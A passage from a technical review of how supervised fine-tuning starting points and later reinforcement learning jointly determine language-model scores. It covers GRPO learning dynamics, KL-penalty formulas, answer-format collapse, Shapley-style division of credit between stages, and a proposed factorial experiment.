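| 2 epochs | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
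| 32 epochs | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs, repaired | 8.1 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, the 32-epoch model scored 1.0 point higher than the 2-epoch model before RL and 2.5 points lower after it. The repair recovered 2.2 of those 2.5 points, even though it lowered the score before RL. Averaging the weights accounted for most of this recovery, with a score of 19.3 without the reset.

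The repaired model ended with higher scores than the 2-epoch model on the other three tests, but this is weak evidence of broader ability. Guessing would score about 25% on two of the tests, which mostly offer four options per question, and about 10% on the third, which offers up to ten. Most of the models scored below these levels, probably because they often failed to give an answer in the expected format.

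The repair also worked on an 8-billion-parameter agent trained for customer-service tasks. In the retail part of the test, the overtrained model reached 70.3% after RL, the repaired one 77.0% and the moderately trained one 78.3%, but in the airline part the overtrained model did best, at 19.9%. The repair is most useful when only the base model and an overtrained model are available. A developer who still has a checkpoint from early in SFT gains little from it.

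The EvoLM results also suggest that a missing learning signal is not the general explanation for these failures. During RL, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the moderately trained one, yet its weights moved less and its reward improved less. The researchers think that long SFT had left its weights in a region where small changes have abrupt effects, which makes useful updates harder to find.

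### Where gaps can be expected to narrow

RL is most likely to narrow the gap between two models when the weaker one already solves some of the RL questions and the stronger one has not been trained so much that RL becomes unstable. Nvidia's SFT-v5 and SFT-v7 fit this description. Both solved more than half of AIME 2024 before RL and kept improving during it.

If the weaker model is below the lower limit, the gap grows. The current-board Sudoku model stayed at zero when RL started after 21% of SFT, but learned to solve puzzles when it started after 43%. If the stronger model is past the upper limit, the gap may close or reverse because that model has lost much of its ability to improve, as happened in EvoLM. A small final gap can therefore mean either that the weaker model caught up or that SFT impaired the stronger one. Comparing both with an earlier checkpoint of the stronger model helps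 show which happened.

No single number of epochs, loss value or entropy value marks either limit across these studies. The lower limit is easier to check, because a developer can sample a group of answers to each RL question and count the groups that contain both successes and failures. For the upper limit, a developer can measure the mismatch between the sampling and training probabilities on the first batch of rollouts. A success rate that falls over the first 50 to 200 steps is also a reason to try an earlier checkpoint.

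## Mathematical accounts of why gaps narrow or persist

Simple equations for how a model learns a single question can predict that the gap between two models closes, persists or reverses, depending on the assumptions. The simplest equations assume that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and that training on one question has no effect on any other.

### A KL penalty preserves the gap in log-odds

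Suppose RL maximises the success rate minus $b$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the model can represent any distribution over answers. Let $p_0$ be the success rate on a question before RL and $p$ the rate after it. The reward treats all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike. The cheapest way to reach a given $p$ is therefore to multiply the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. The KL divergence then depends only on the two success rates, and RL maximises

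$$p - b\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{b}.$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives equivalent formulas. They follow from a result that control theorists knew by 2007, according to the history in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

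Every starting point gains the same amount, $1/b$, in log-odds, so only the gap in percentage points shrinks.

| Penalty strength $b$ | Start at 30% | Start at 50% | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before RL | 30.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 88.1 | 12.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 95.9 | 98.2 | 2.3 | 0.85 |

DeepSeekMath's much weaker penalty of 0.04 would add 25 to the log-odds, enough to raise the success rate on a question from one in a million to more than 99.99%. If RL reached this optimum, almost no gap would remain on any question, so the gaps that do remain must have another cause.

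GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the result. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses a version of GRPO that finds the best policy in each round and then recalculates the advantages. In each round, the log-odds become those of the starting model plus

$$\frac{1}{b\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the success rate from the previous round. (A small constant again prevents division by zero.) This gain is smallest at a success rate of 50% and increases above it, so a stronger model can gain more than a weaker one. With $b = 1.4$, repeating the formula takes a model from 50% to almost 100%, while a model that starts at 30% gets stuck at 66%. A penalty that strong is unusual, but the example shows that a KL penalty can widen a gap.

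Mroueh also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, with $b = 0.1$. At that strength, the formula adds at least 20 to the log-odds, so the success rate should have ended near 100% on almost every question the model could sometimes solve. But the average success rate on test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%. The model had to generalise to those questions from the training questions, and Mroueh also points to computational and statistical errors as reasons for the shortfall. Real RL runs stop far from the optimum, so their gaps depend on how fast each model learns.

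### Without a penalty, the weaker model runs late

Suppose there is no penalty and the model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, which is its log-odds of answering the question correctly. A small increase in $\theta$ raises the log-probability of a correct answer at a rate of $1-p$ and lowers that of a wrong answer at a rate of $p$. With many rollouts, GRPO gives correct answers an advantage of $(1-p)/\sigma$ and wrong answers $-p/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

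$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sigma}\cdot(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot\frac{-p}{\sigma}\cdot(-p) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The success rate changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of $\theta$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \big(p(1-p)\big)^{1.5}.$$

Time here is proportional to the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The speed of learning depends only on the current success rate, so every model follows the same curve from wherever it starts. The time needed to go from 50% to $p$ is

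$$t = \frac{2(2p-1)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is negative for success rates below 50%. At 30% it is −1.75, so a model that starts at 30% stays 1.75 time units behind one that starts at 50%.

| Start | Delay behind the 50% start | After 10 units | After 20 units | After 30 units |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
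| 1% | 19.7 | 3.8 | 53.8 | 96.6 |

With starting values of 30% and 50%, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 1.4 after ten units. It also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.85 to 0.35, unlike in the model with a penalty. With starting values of 1% and 10%, the gap first grows from 9 points to 84, then falls below 3.

Learning is fastest at a success rate of 50%. The gap therefore narrows only while the weaker model's success rate is closer to 50% than the stronger model's, which happens when the two rates average more than 50%. The JustRL models broadly fit this rule, since the tests on which their gap closed most had starting scores averaging above 50%, and those on which it barely changed had averages of 35% or lower. Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter pair does not fit it on LiveCodeBench v5, where the gap halved although the starting scores averaged 43%. A test combines questions with very different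 success rates, so the curve for one question is only a rough guide to the overall score.

The length of the delay also depends on the assumptions. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, let each update change the distribution over answers directly instead of through a single parameter. With GRPO's weighting, their equation becomes

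$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $b$ now limits how far the model moves in each update. Reaching 95% from a start of 1% takes 2.2 times as long as from 50% in this version, compared with 3.4 times as long in the one-parameter version. Both versions predict that the weaker model eventually catches up.

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) gives a more detailed analysis in which this prediction can fail. The size of a GRPO update depends on both $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a "gradient gap", which measures how much the gradients from correct and wrong answers differ. The one-parameter model holds this gap constant. If SFT leaves two models with the same success rate but different gradient gaps, they can learn at different speeds. That could be one reason why SFT methods with equal scores before RL produced unequal scores after it, though none of those experiments measured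 the gradient gap. The paper also finds that GRPO can overshoot as the success rate approaches 100%, which the one-parameter model's smooth curve never does.

### Questions that a model almost never solves

The delay equation assumes unlimited rollouts. With $G$ rollouts and a success rate of $p$, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-(1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 contains a correct answer 7.7% of the time. If the question comes up ten times during a run, the chance of at least one correct answer across all 80 rollouts is 55%. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance is 0.8%, so in most runs the question contributes nothing to training.

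A language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so no question is strictly impossible. But some questions are effectively out of reach in a run of limited length, and models that can reach different questions level off at different scores. The invented models below take a 100-question test. Each solves its reachable questions at the same rate and never solves the others. RL raises that rate for ten time units along the delay curve.

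| Model | Reachable questions | Success rate on each | Score before RL | Pass@8 before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 50% | 40.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| B | 80 | 30% | 24.0 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| C | 50 | 80% | 40.0 | 50.0 | 48.9 |

Models A and C start level, with B 16 points behind. After RL, B has almost caught up with A and has overtaken C, which finishes 28 points behind A. Pass@8 before RL approximates the share of questions that are reachable, so it predicts the final scores much better than the ordinary score does, as pass@64 did for Kang and colleagues.

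The RL recipe also affects where a model levels off. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. With GRPO, the model levelled off at about 74%. With methods that give more weight to hard questions, it kept improving and reached about 80%. These methods also learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, and removing that feature from one of them lowered its score. On two models that had already gone through SFT, the choice of weighting made no noticeable difference. Late in one of those runs, hardly any questions had a low but nonzero success rate, so the extra weight rarely applied.

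Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, found that how questions are weighted can affect performance after SFT when the score allows many attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems and measured pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6. The model scored 62.5% with a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, and 66.0% with a version that gives hard questions more weight.

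Training on one question also affects performance on others, which the invented example ignores. In Mroueh's experiment, the model barely improved on test questions that it had never solved in 50 attempts. But Nvidia's models learned to solve programming problems that their starting models had failed to solve in 64 or 128 attempts, so practice on some questions can help a model solve others. Practice can also do harm, because updates from questions of different difficulty interfere with each other, according to evidence cited by Decugis and colleagues.

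### When RL selects a method the model already knows

The single-question equations do not describe what SFT teaches. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which the model multiplies a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples are long and include the running product at every step, while the rest contain only the final answer. A network can easily learn the step-by-step method, but the number of examples it needs to learn to give the answer directly is believed to grow exponentially with the length of the list.

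If a fraction $c$ of the examples are long, the model learns to write a long, correct answer with probability $c$. Otherwise it gives a short answer that is no better than a coin flip. The RL method in their proof keeps the model's correct answers and trains on them. All the long answers survive this filter but only half of the short ones do, so the new fraction of long answers is

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)/2} = \frac{2c}{1+c}.$$

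The odds of a long answer double every round. Once the share of long answers, $c$, passes one third, a model that always chooses the most likely next token writes only long answers, and its accuracy jumps from chance to 100%. A model that starts with 25% long answers needs one round to pass that threshold, one that starts with 1% needs six, and one that starts with 0.1% needs nine.

Doubling the odds adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, as the KL penalty does. The gap between two models' log-odds of using the long method therefore stays the same, while their accuracy becomes equal within a few rounds. In this account, RL closes the accuracy gap because both models can already use the method and differ only in how often they do.

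The proof covers a simple linear model trained with a reward that checks every step. Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. With lists of 50 numbers and 25% long examples in the training data, accuracy was still near chance after next-token training on about ten million examples. GRPO then raised it rapidly with a tiny fraction of that number. Starting GRPO too early sometimes failed, even though the answers became longer.

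They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included reasoning. Even with up to 30 epochs of SFT, the model did not match the baseline, which was the best model from SFT on examples that all included reasoning. RL quickly raised it to the baseline, even when started from the checkpoint after the first epoch. That checkpoint mostly gave short answers at first, then gradually switched to the reasoning style of the 5%. This shows that an early checkpoint can reach a fixed baseline through RL, but not that all the checkpoints eventually reached the same score.

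The model kept improving past the baseline, and by the end its answers no longer resembled the SFT examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this later progress drew on what the model had learned in pretraining. If so, two SFT versions of the same base model could converge further because they share that knowledge.

The theory fails when SFT has not taught the useful method at all. In the hardest multiplication task, with seven-digit numbers and 10% long examples, a small model trained from scratch did not learn the long method with any of three random seeds, and RL could not correct this.

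### When one answer format takes over

Filtering for correct answers should favour whichever format is right most often. If one format is right 40% of the time and another 20%, each round doubles the ratio of the first to the second, so the first should become the more common of the two even if it starts out rare.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of data to test how RL changes which format a model uses. Each collection of worked solutions had a recognisable style. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are programs, in a different style for each, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. They then ran RL on school mathematics questions, mostly with PPO.

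A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the RL questions. Its accuracy rose most during that switch. Nearly every PPO run ended with one dominant format, usually the one that was most accurate before RL.

There were exceptions. The researchers pretrained one model on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. It initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but RL moved it to the TinyGSM style. Another model, with eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1, began with a similar mixture. RL moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, although its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start. The second model's accuracy fell near the end of training and finished below the first model's.

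The filtering calculation assumes that each format's accuracy stays fixed, but RL changes it during training. The less accurate format may have improved fast enough to become dominant, though the experiment does not test this. Whatever the reason, two models that started with a similar mix of answer formats ended up with different formats and different scores.

Model size also changed the outcome. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three collections shifted to answering in ordinary language, even though that had been its rarest format and was less accurate than its TinyGSM-style answers. Comparisons between models of different sizes are therefore weak evidence about whether two models of the same size will converge from different starting points.

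Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500 before and after RL on the easier school questions. Three models pretrained on mixtures with OpenMathInstruct2 started between 33.4% and 34.6% and finished between 43.6% and 44.4%. A model whose only worked solutions came from TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. Its gap to the model with all three collections grew from 28.6 points to 34.2, as the delay equation predicts for two scores that average well below 50%. In log-odds, though, the gap shrank from 2.3 to 2.0.

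### Equal scores from different policies

Even a perfect score leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. Dymetman points out that when a question has several correct answers, infinitely many policies score 100% on it. One policy may always give the same correct answer while another varies among them, and both receive the same reward.

In theory, a very weak KL penalty would select the policy among these that removes the wrong answers and keeps the starting model's relative preferences among the correct ones. Suppose one model solves a problem by algebra 24% of the time and by writing a program 6% of the time, while another does so 10% and 40% of the time. They start with success rates of 30% and 50%. In the limit as the penalty approaches zero, both reach 100% but still differ in method, with the first using algebra for 80% of its answers and the second for only 20%.

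Real models may be unable to represent that ideal policy. Dymetman gives an example in which a three-token sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule in general. As the penalty weakens, the model concentrates its probability on sequences that repeat a single token. At $b = 0.2$, three such sequences have 97% of the probability, and at $b = 0.1$, one of them has 97%. The model's score approaches 100%, but it stops producing most of the correct sequences.

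A weak penalty also reduced variety in Echo Chamber. With a multiplier of 0.001, the 150-million-parameter model settled on one format and its pass@64 declined slightly. With 0.01, it kept some answers in ordinary language and its pass@64 held steady. The two policies had similar pass@1 scores, but they came from the same starting point, so the comparison doesn't test whether differently fine-tuned models converge.

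Even without an explicit KL penalty, RL can keep a model near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal report that RL on a model's own answers tends to find solutions to a new task that have a small KL divergence from the original model. In their experiments with language and robotics models, RL preserved earlier abilities better than SFT did at similar performance on the new task. Two SFT models that reach the same score through RL may therefore differ on tasks they were not trained on during RL, because each has stayed close to a different starting point.

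## Dividing the credit between the starting point and RL

When RL brings unequal models closer together, that does not by itself show that RL matters more than the starting point. The gap must really have narrowed, the narrowing must show how much RL contributed, and the two starting points must differ in everything that a starting point can contribute. In Nvidia's comparison of the DeepSeek model with SFT-v7, the gap narrowed on only six of eight tests, and even on those six the rest of the argument fails.

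### What a narrowing gap measures

On AIME 2024, the four scores from Liu and colleagues form a two-by-two table:

| | Without RL | With RL | RL adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weaker SFT (DeepSeek model) | 55.5 | 69.0 | 13.5 |
| Stronger SFT (SFT-v7) | 62.0 | 72.6 | 10.6 |
| Better SFT adds | 6.5 | 3.6 | |

The gap changed by 3.6 − 6.5, or −2.9 points. RL's two gains also differ by 10.6 − 13.5, or −2.9 points. With $a$ for the stronger model, $b$ for the weaker one, and subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after RL, the two differences are always equal:

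$$(a_1 - b_1) - (a_0 - b_0) = (a_1 - a_0) - (b_1 - b_0).$$

Statisticians call this quantity the interaction. It measures how much RL's gain depends on the starting point, regardless of the gain's overall size. If RL had added ten more points to both models, its contribution would be ten points larger, but the gap would have narrowed by the same amount.

In the JustRL pair, RL halved the gap between the two models, but the starting point still affected scores more than RL did. Averaged over nine tests, the model with the better start led by 19.1 points before RL and 9.5 after it, for a mean lead of 14.3. RL added 17.2 points to the weaker model and 7.6 to the stronger one, for a mean gain of 12.4.

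### Averaging over both orders

The credit each stage gets for a final score depends on which one is counted first. On AIME 2024, the stronger SFT model with RL scores 17.1 points higher than the weaker one without RL. If we count better SFT first, it accounts for 6.5 of those points and RL for 10.6. If we count RL first, it accounts for 13.5 and better SFT for 3.6.

One solution is to average over both orders, which gives RL about 12.1 points and better SFT about 5.1. This is the two-factor case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses it to divide credit among cooperating models, lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

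- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable contributors get equal shares.
- A contributor that never changes the result gets nothing.
- When two problems are added together, so are the shares.

With two factors, the rule splits the interaction equally between them. The equal split is a fairness convention, and nothing in the training process requires it.

The table applies the same calculation to all eight tests.

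| Test | RL adds to weaker start | RL adds to stronger start | Credit to RL | Credit to better SFT | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 5.1 | −2.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 10.3 | +1.8 |
| HMMT 2025 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 6.9 | +4.2 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 7.9 | −0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 14.2 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 8.3 | −5.8 |
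| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.9 | −1.7 |
| EvalPlus | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | −2.8 |

RL gets at least as much credit as better SFT on every test, including the two where the gap grew. On average, RL gets 9.1 points and better SFT gets 6.3. The credits are also more precise than the interactions. If sampling answers gives each score a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the standard deviation is 0.7 points for each credit and 1.4 for each interaction.

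This comparison favours RL, however, because it measures RL against no RL, but good SFT against slightly less good SFT. Ding and colleagues' short RL runs with Llama 3.2 can be used to compare no SFT with SFT on 889,000 examples. Averaged in the same way, SFT accounts for 66.5 points there and RL for 1.8, so the division of credit depends heavily on what each stage is compared with.

### Substitutes and complements

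A negative interaction means that the two stages are substitutes, so each adds less when the other is present. Better SFT raised the AIME 2024 score by 6.5 points before RL and by 3.6 points after it. This would happen if both stages taught some of the same things, or if the stronger SFT model had fewer solvable problems left to learn.

A positive interaction means better SFT and RL are complements, so each adds more when combined with the other. On HMMT, better SFT raised the score by 4.8 points without RL and by 9.0 points with it. SFT-v7 may have solved more of the hard problems often enough for RL to reinforce the solutions. Comparing the two SFT models on HMMT before RL would have underestimated the better model's lead after RL by almost half.

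The sign of the interaction depends on the test and sometimes on the scale. In log-odds, the sign stays the same on six of the eight tests but becomes positive on MATH-500 and BRUMO, where the interaction was already close to zero.

How the credit divides also depends on which part of the starting point changes. When Bansal and colleagues added mathematical text to pretraining, RL's gain on the MATH benchmark became much larger, so the text and RL together improved performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. Using a larger model did not increase RL's gain, so the gains from size and RL were roughly additive.

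Changing the order of training can produce a different model, whereas the averaging calculation changes only the order of counting. In the experiments by Acikgoz and colleagues, on-policy distillation prepared a 4-billion-parameter model well for RL. When RL came first, the model reached 38.5% and then fell to 28.4% during distillation. The two sequences did not use the same data for each stage, so order may not be the only cause. Still, assigning distillation a fixed number of points would be misleading, because it helped before RL and hurt after it.

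### What a shared base model and teacher hide

Nvidia's starting points all share one base model, and the two JustRL models share another. A shared base model contributes to all four cells of the table, so its contribution cancels out and the base model gets no credit.

The base model may cause the convergence. Suppose RL brings two SFT versions of one base model to 70% and 71%, and two versions of another to 40% and 41%. RL appears to have erased the effect of the starting point within each pair, but the choice of base model accounts for nearly all of the difference across the four models. Kang and colleagues found flat final scores with Qwen3 but not with Mistral, which is consistent with the base model causing the convergence.

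A distilled model also starts with some of the gains from its teacher's RL. Acikgoz and colleagues measured this by distilling from a 14-billion-parameter teacher before and after RL raised the teacher's accuracy from 42% to about 57%. The students' best scores were 33.6% when distilled from the teacher before RL and between 38.5% and 43.7% when distilled from it afterward. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher on its own correct solutions, which did not improve it, and its students scored about the same as those distilled before RL.

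They also combined the teacher's RL with a brief round of SFT for the student:

| | Original teacher | Teacher after RL |
|---|---:|---:|
| No SFT before distillation | 29.2 | 42.2 |
| Brief SFT before distillation | 35.3 | 43.8 |

Averaged over both orders, the teacher's RL accounts for 10.8 of the 14.6 points and the student's SFT for 3.9. If these students then went through RL, a two-by-two table like Nvidia's would count all 14.6 points toward the starting point. All of Nvidia's SFT models were trained on answers generated by DeepSeek-R1, so "better SFT" there partly means more training to imitate a model that had itself been trained with RL.

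### Does the main gain come from RL or from the inherited model?

*ACLArena*, published in September 2026, argues that SFT establishes valid behaviour and RL supplies the main gains in capability. Its best evidence comes from two tasks on which the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL with no SFT. The model's score rose from 6.5% to 25.8% on AIME 2026 and from 46.0% to 86.2% on IFEval.

On search tasks, the model's score on a set of factual questions rose from 13.3% to 49.9% after SFT followed by RL. The study reports no score between the two stages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each. The model had formatting failures under RL alone, which suggests that SFT and RL complemented each other on these tasks.

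In another *ACLArena* experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on answers from their RL-trained models and ran no RL afterwards. The resulting model achieved about 95% of RL's gain on the factual questions and 70% to 74% on AIME, but at most 39% on IFEval and 22% on a customer-service test. RL may have been necessary to discover how to produce the answers, but SFT could pass on most of the ability for the factual questions and AIME.

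*MMFineReason* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, attributes more of the gains in mathematics and logic to SFT than to RL. SFT raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 53.9% to 67.6% on a visual mathematics test and from 55.3% to 68.7% on a logic test. RL had inconsistent effects on mathematics and helped more on general tests, such as understanding diagrams and charts. But the study measured RL's effect after SFT, and if the two stages can substitute for each other, RL would have appeared more valuable without SFT before it.

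The opposing position is that the starting model determines what RL can do. *Primitives and Paths*, from November 2026, tested this position with two simple operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Anqi Qu gave three small models six kinds of SFT and then ran GRPO three times from each checkpoint.

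Models that had practised only one operation scored zero before and after RL. Models that had practised both operations separately performed each almost perfectly but never solved a combined test problem before RL. The table compares this second group with models that also saw 300 combined examples. Scores after RL are averages over the three runs.

| Base model | Separate practice: before RL | After RL | With 300 combined examples: before RL | After RL | Interaction |
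|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.1 | 98.8 | +23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 86.8 | +67.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 47.6 | 96.0 | 98.9 | −44.7 |

Fine-tuning on the same 300 examples increased the gain from RL in both Qwen models but reduced it in Gemma. This may be because RL already had enough to build on in Gemma without them. According to its logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL.

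This is strong evidence that RL needs some successes to reinforce, but weaker evidence for the paper's idea that developers should check whether a model has each component skill. Some models that had seen the second operation only inside combined problems scored 0% or 1% on it alone, yet RL raised their scores on combined problems to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the results do not show that testing component skills improves predictions.

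The two positions are partly compatible. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write solutions, but used the RL-trained version's token wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of RL's gain. The base model could choose most of the tokens itself, but it needed the RL model's choices at a few points to reach the right answer.

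### Score, variation and cost

Much of the disagreement comes from using "contribution" to mean different things, including how many points a stage adds and how much of the variation between final models it explains. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions even for the same experiment.

In *Primitives and Paths*, RL raised the average score across the 18 combinations of base model and SFT from 14.3% to 32.6%, so it supplied more than half of the average final score. Because every model received the same RL, RL explains none of the variation in final scores. The kind of SFT explains 83% of that variation, the choice of base model explains 5%, and the remaining 12% comes from particular combinations of the two and from chance.

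The starting point's 83% share of the variation also depends on which starting points were compared. These ranged from models that could not learn the task to one that had almost mastered it. Among starting points as similar as SFT-v5 and SFT-v7, the share could be much smaller.

The third meaning of credit is how much each stage improves performance relative to the resources it uses. RL's gain of 12.1 points on AIME 2024 might be less efficient than the 5.1 points from better SFT if RL took ten times as much compute.

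Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this trade-off in chess, where they had enough compute to train many models from scratch. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them all with one SFT recipe and ran RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. With a small compute budget, using nearly all of it for pretraining worked best. As the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, RL's share of the compute in the combinations with the best pass@1 rose from 5% to 32%. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of the same compute.

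*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) includes SFT in the trade-off. In its model, a simple learner makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT gives a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong, while RL gives a reward only if the whole series is right. If the learner gets each decision right with probability $P$, it earns the reward for a series of $T$ decisions with probability $P^T$. With six decisions, this is 5% when $P$ is 60% and 26% when $P$ is 80%, so doing some SFT first makes early RL much faster.

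With 30% of the SFT labels wrong, SFT alone did better than RL alone at small budgets and worse at large ones. Using both was best throughout the range studied. With 20% wrong, the best share of compute for RL first rose and then fell as the total budget grew. These results are useful mainly as a warning against a fixed rule for dividing compute, since the learner is far simpler than a language model and the budget leaves out the resources needed to obtain labels. For distilled models, those resources could include the teacher's own RL.

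### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the base model, the SFT and the amount of RL in every combination. A feasible version could use three base models from different families and four starting points for each:

- no SFT;
- SFT on solutions written by people;
- SFT on solutions from a teacher before the teacher's own RL;
- SFT on solutions from the same teacher after its RL.

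Repeating each kind of SFT three times and running RL three times from every resulting checkpoint would take 90 RL runs. Testing each run at several points until its score levels off would show the effect of RL length without more runs, as long as the learning rate stays constant.

Drawing a conclusion about SFT data requires repeating both SFT and RL. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three RL runs from one SFT checkpoint had a standard deviation of about 1 point. With that much variation, three RL runs from each of two checkpoints would usually be enough to detect an interaction of 2.9 points, ignoring noise from the test itself. But this would establish a difference only between those two checkpoints, and SFT runs vary too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation between their SFT runs was about twice the sampling noise.

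The final scores could then be described by

$$y = \mu + B + S + R + BS + BR + SR + BSR + u + v + e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $B$, $S$ and $R$ are the average effects of the base model, the kind of SFT and the amount of RL. The products are interactions between these effects, $u$ and $v$ are chance differences between SFT runs and between RL runs, and $e$ is evaluation noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a similar analysis for agents that navigate small grid worlds, separating differences between training runs from differences between maps and from evaluation noise.

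If the position in *ACLArena* holds generally, $R$ should be large and fairly consistent across base models and kinds of SFT. If the inherited model determines what RL can do, $BR$ and $SR$ should be large, and some combinations should gain almost nothing from RL. If a shared base model causes convergence, gaps should close between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. The two teacher conditions would show whether a student's own RL can make up for a teacher trained without RL.

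Measuring the effect of stage order would need a separate comparison, like the one in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). It trains some models with SFT, DPO and then GRPO, and others with SFT, GRPO and then DPO, because results from a single order don't distinguish a stage's own effect from what the model inherited from earlier stages.

Finally, researchers should choose the SFT checkpoints before seeing any results after RL. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) selected its reference starting point by score after RL. That is a sensible way to find a strong model, but in this experiment it would favour starting points that had lucky RL runs.
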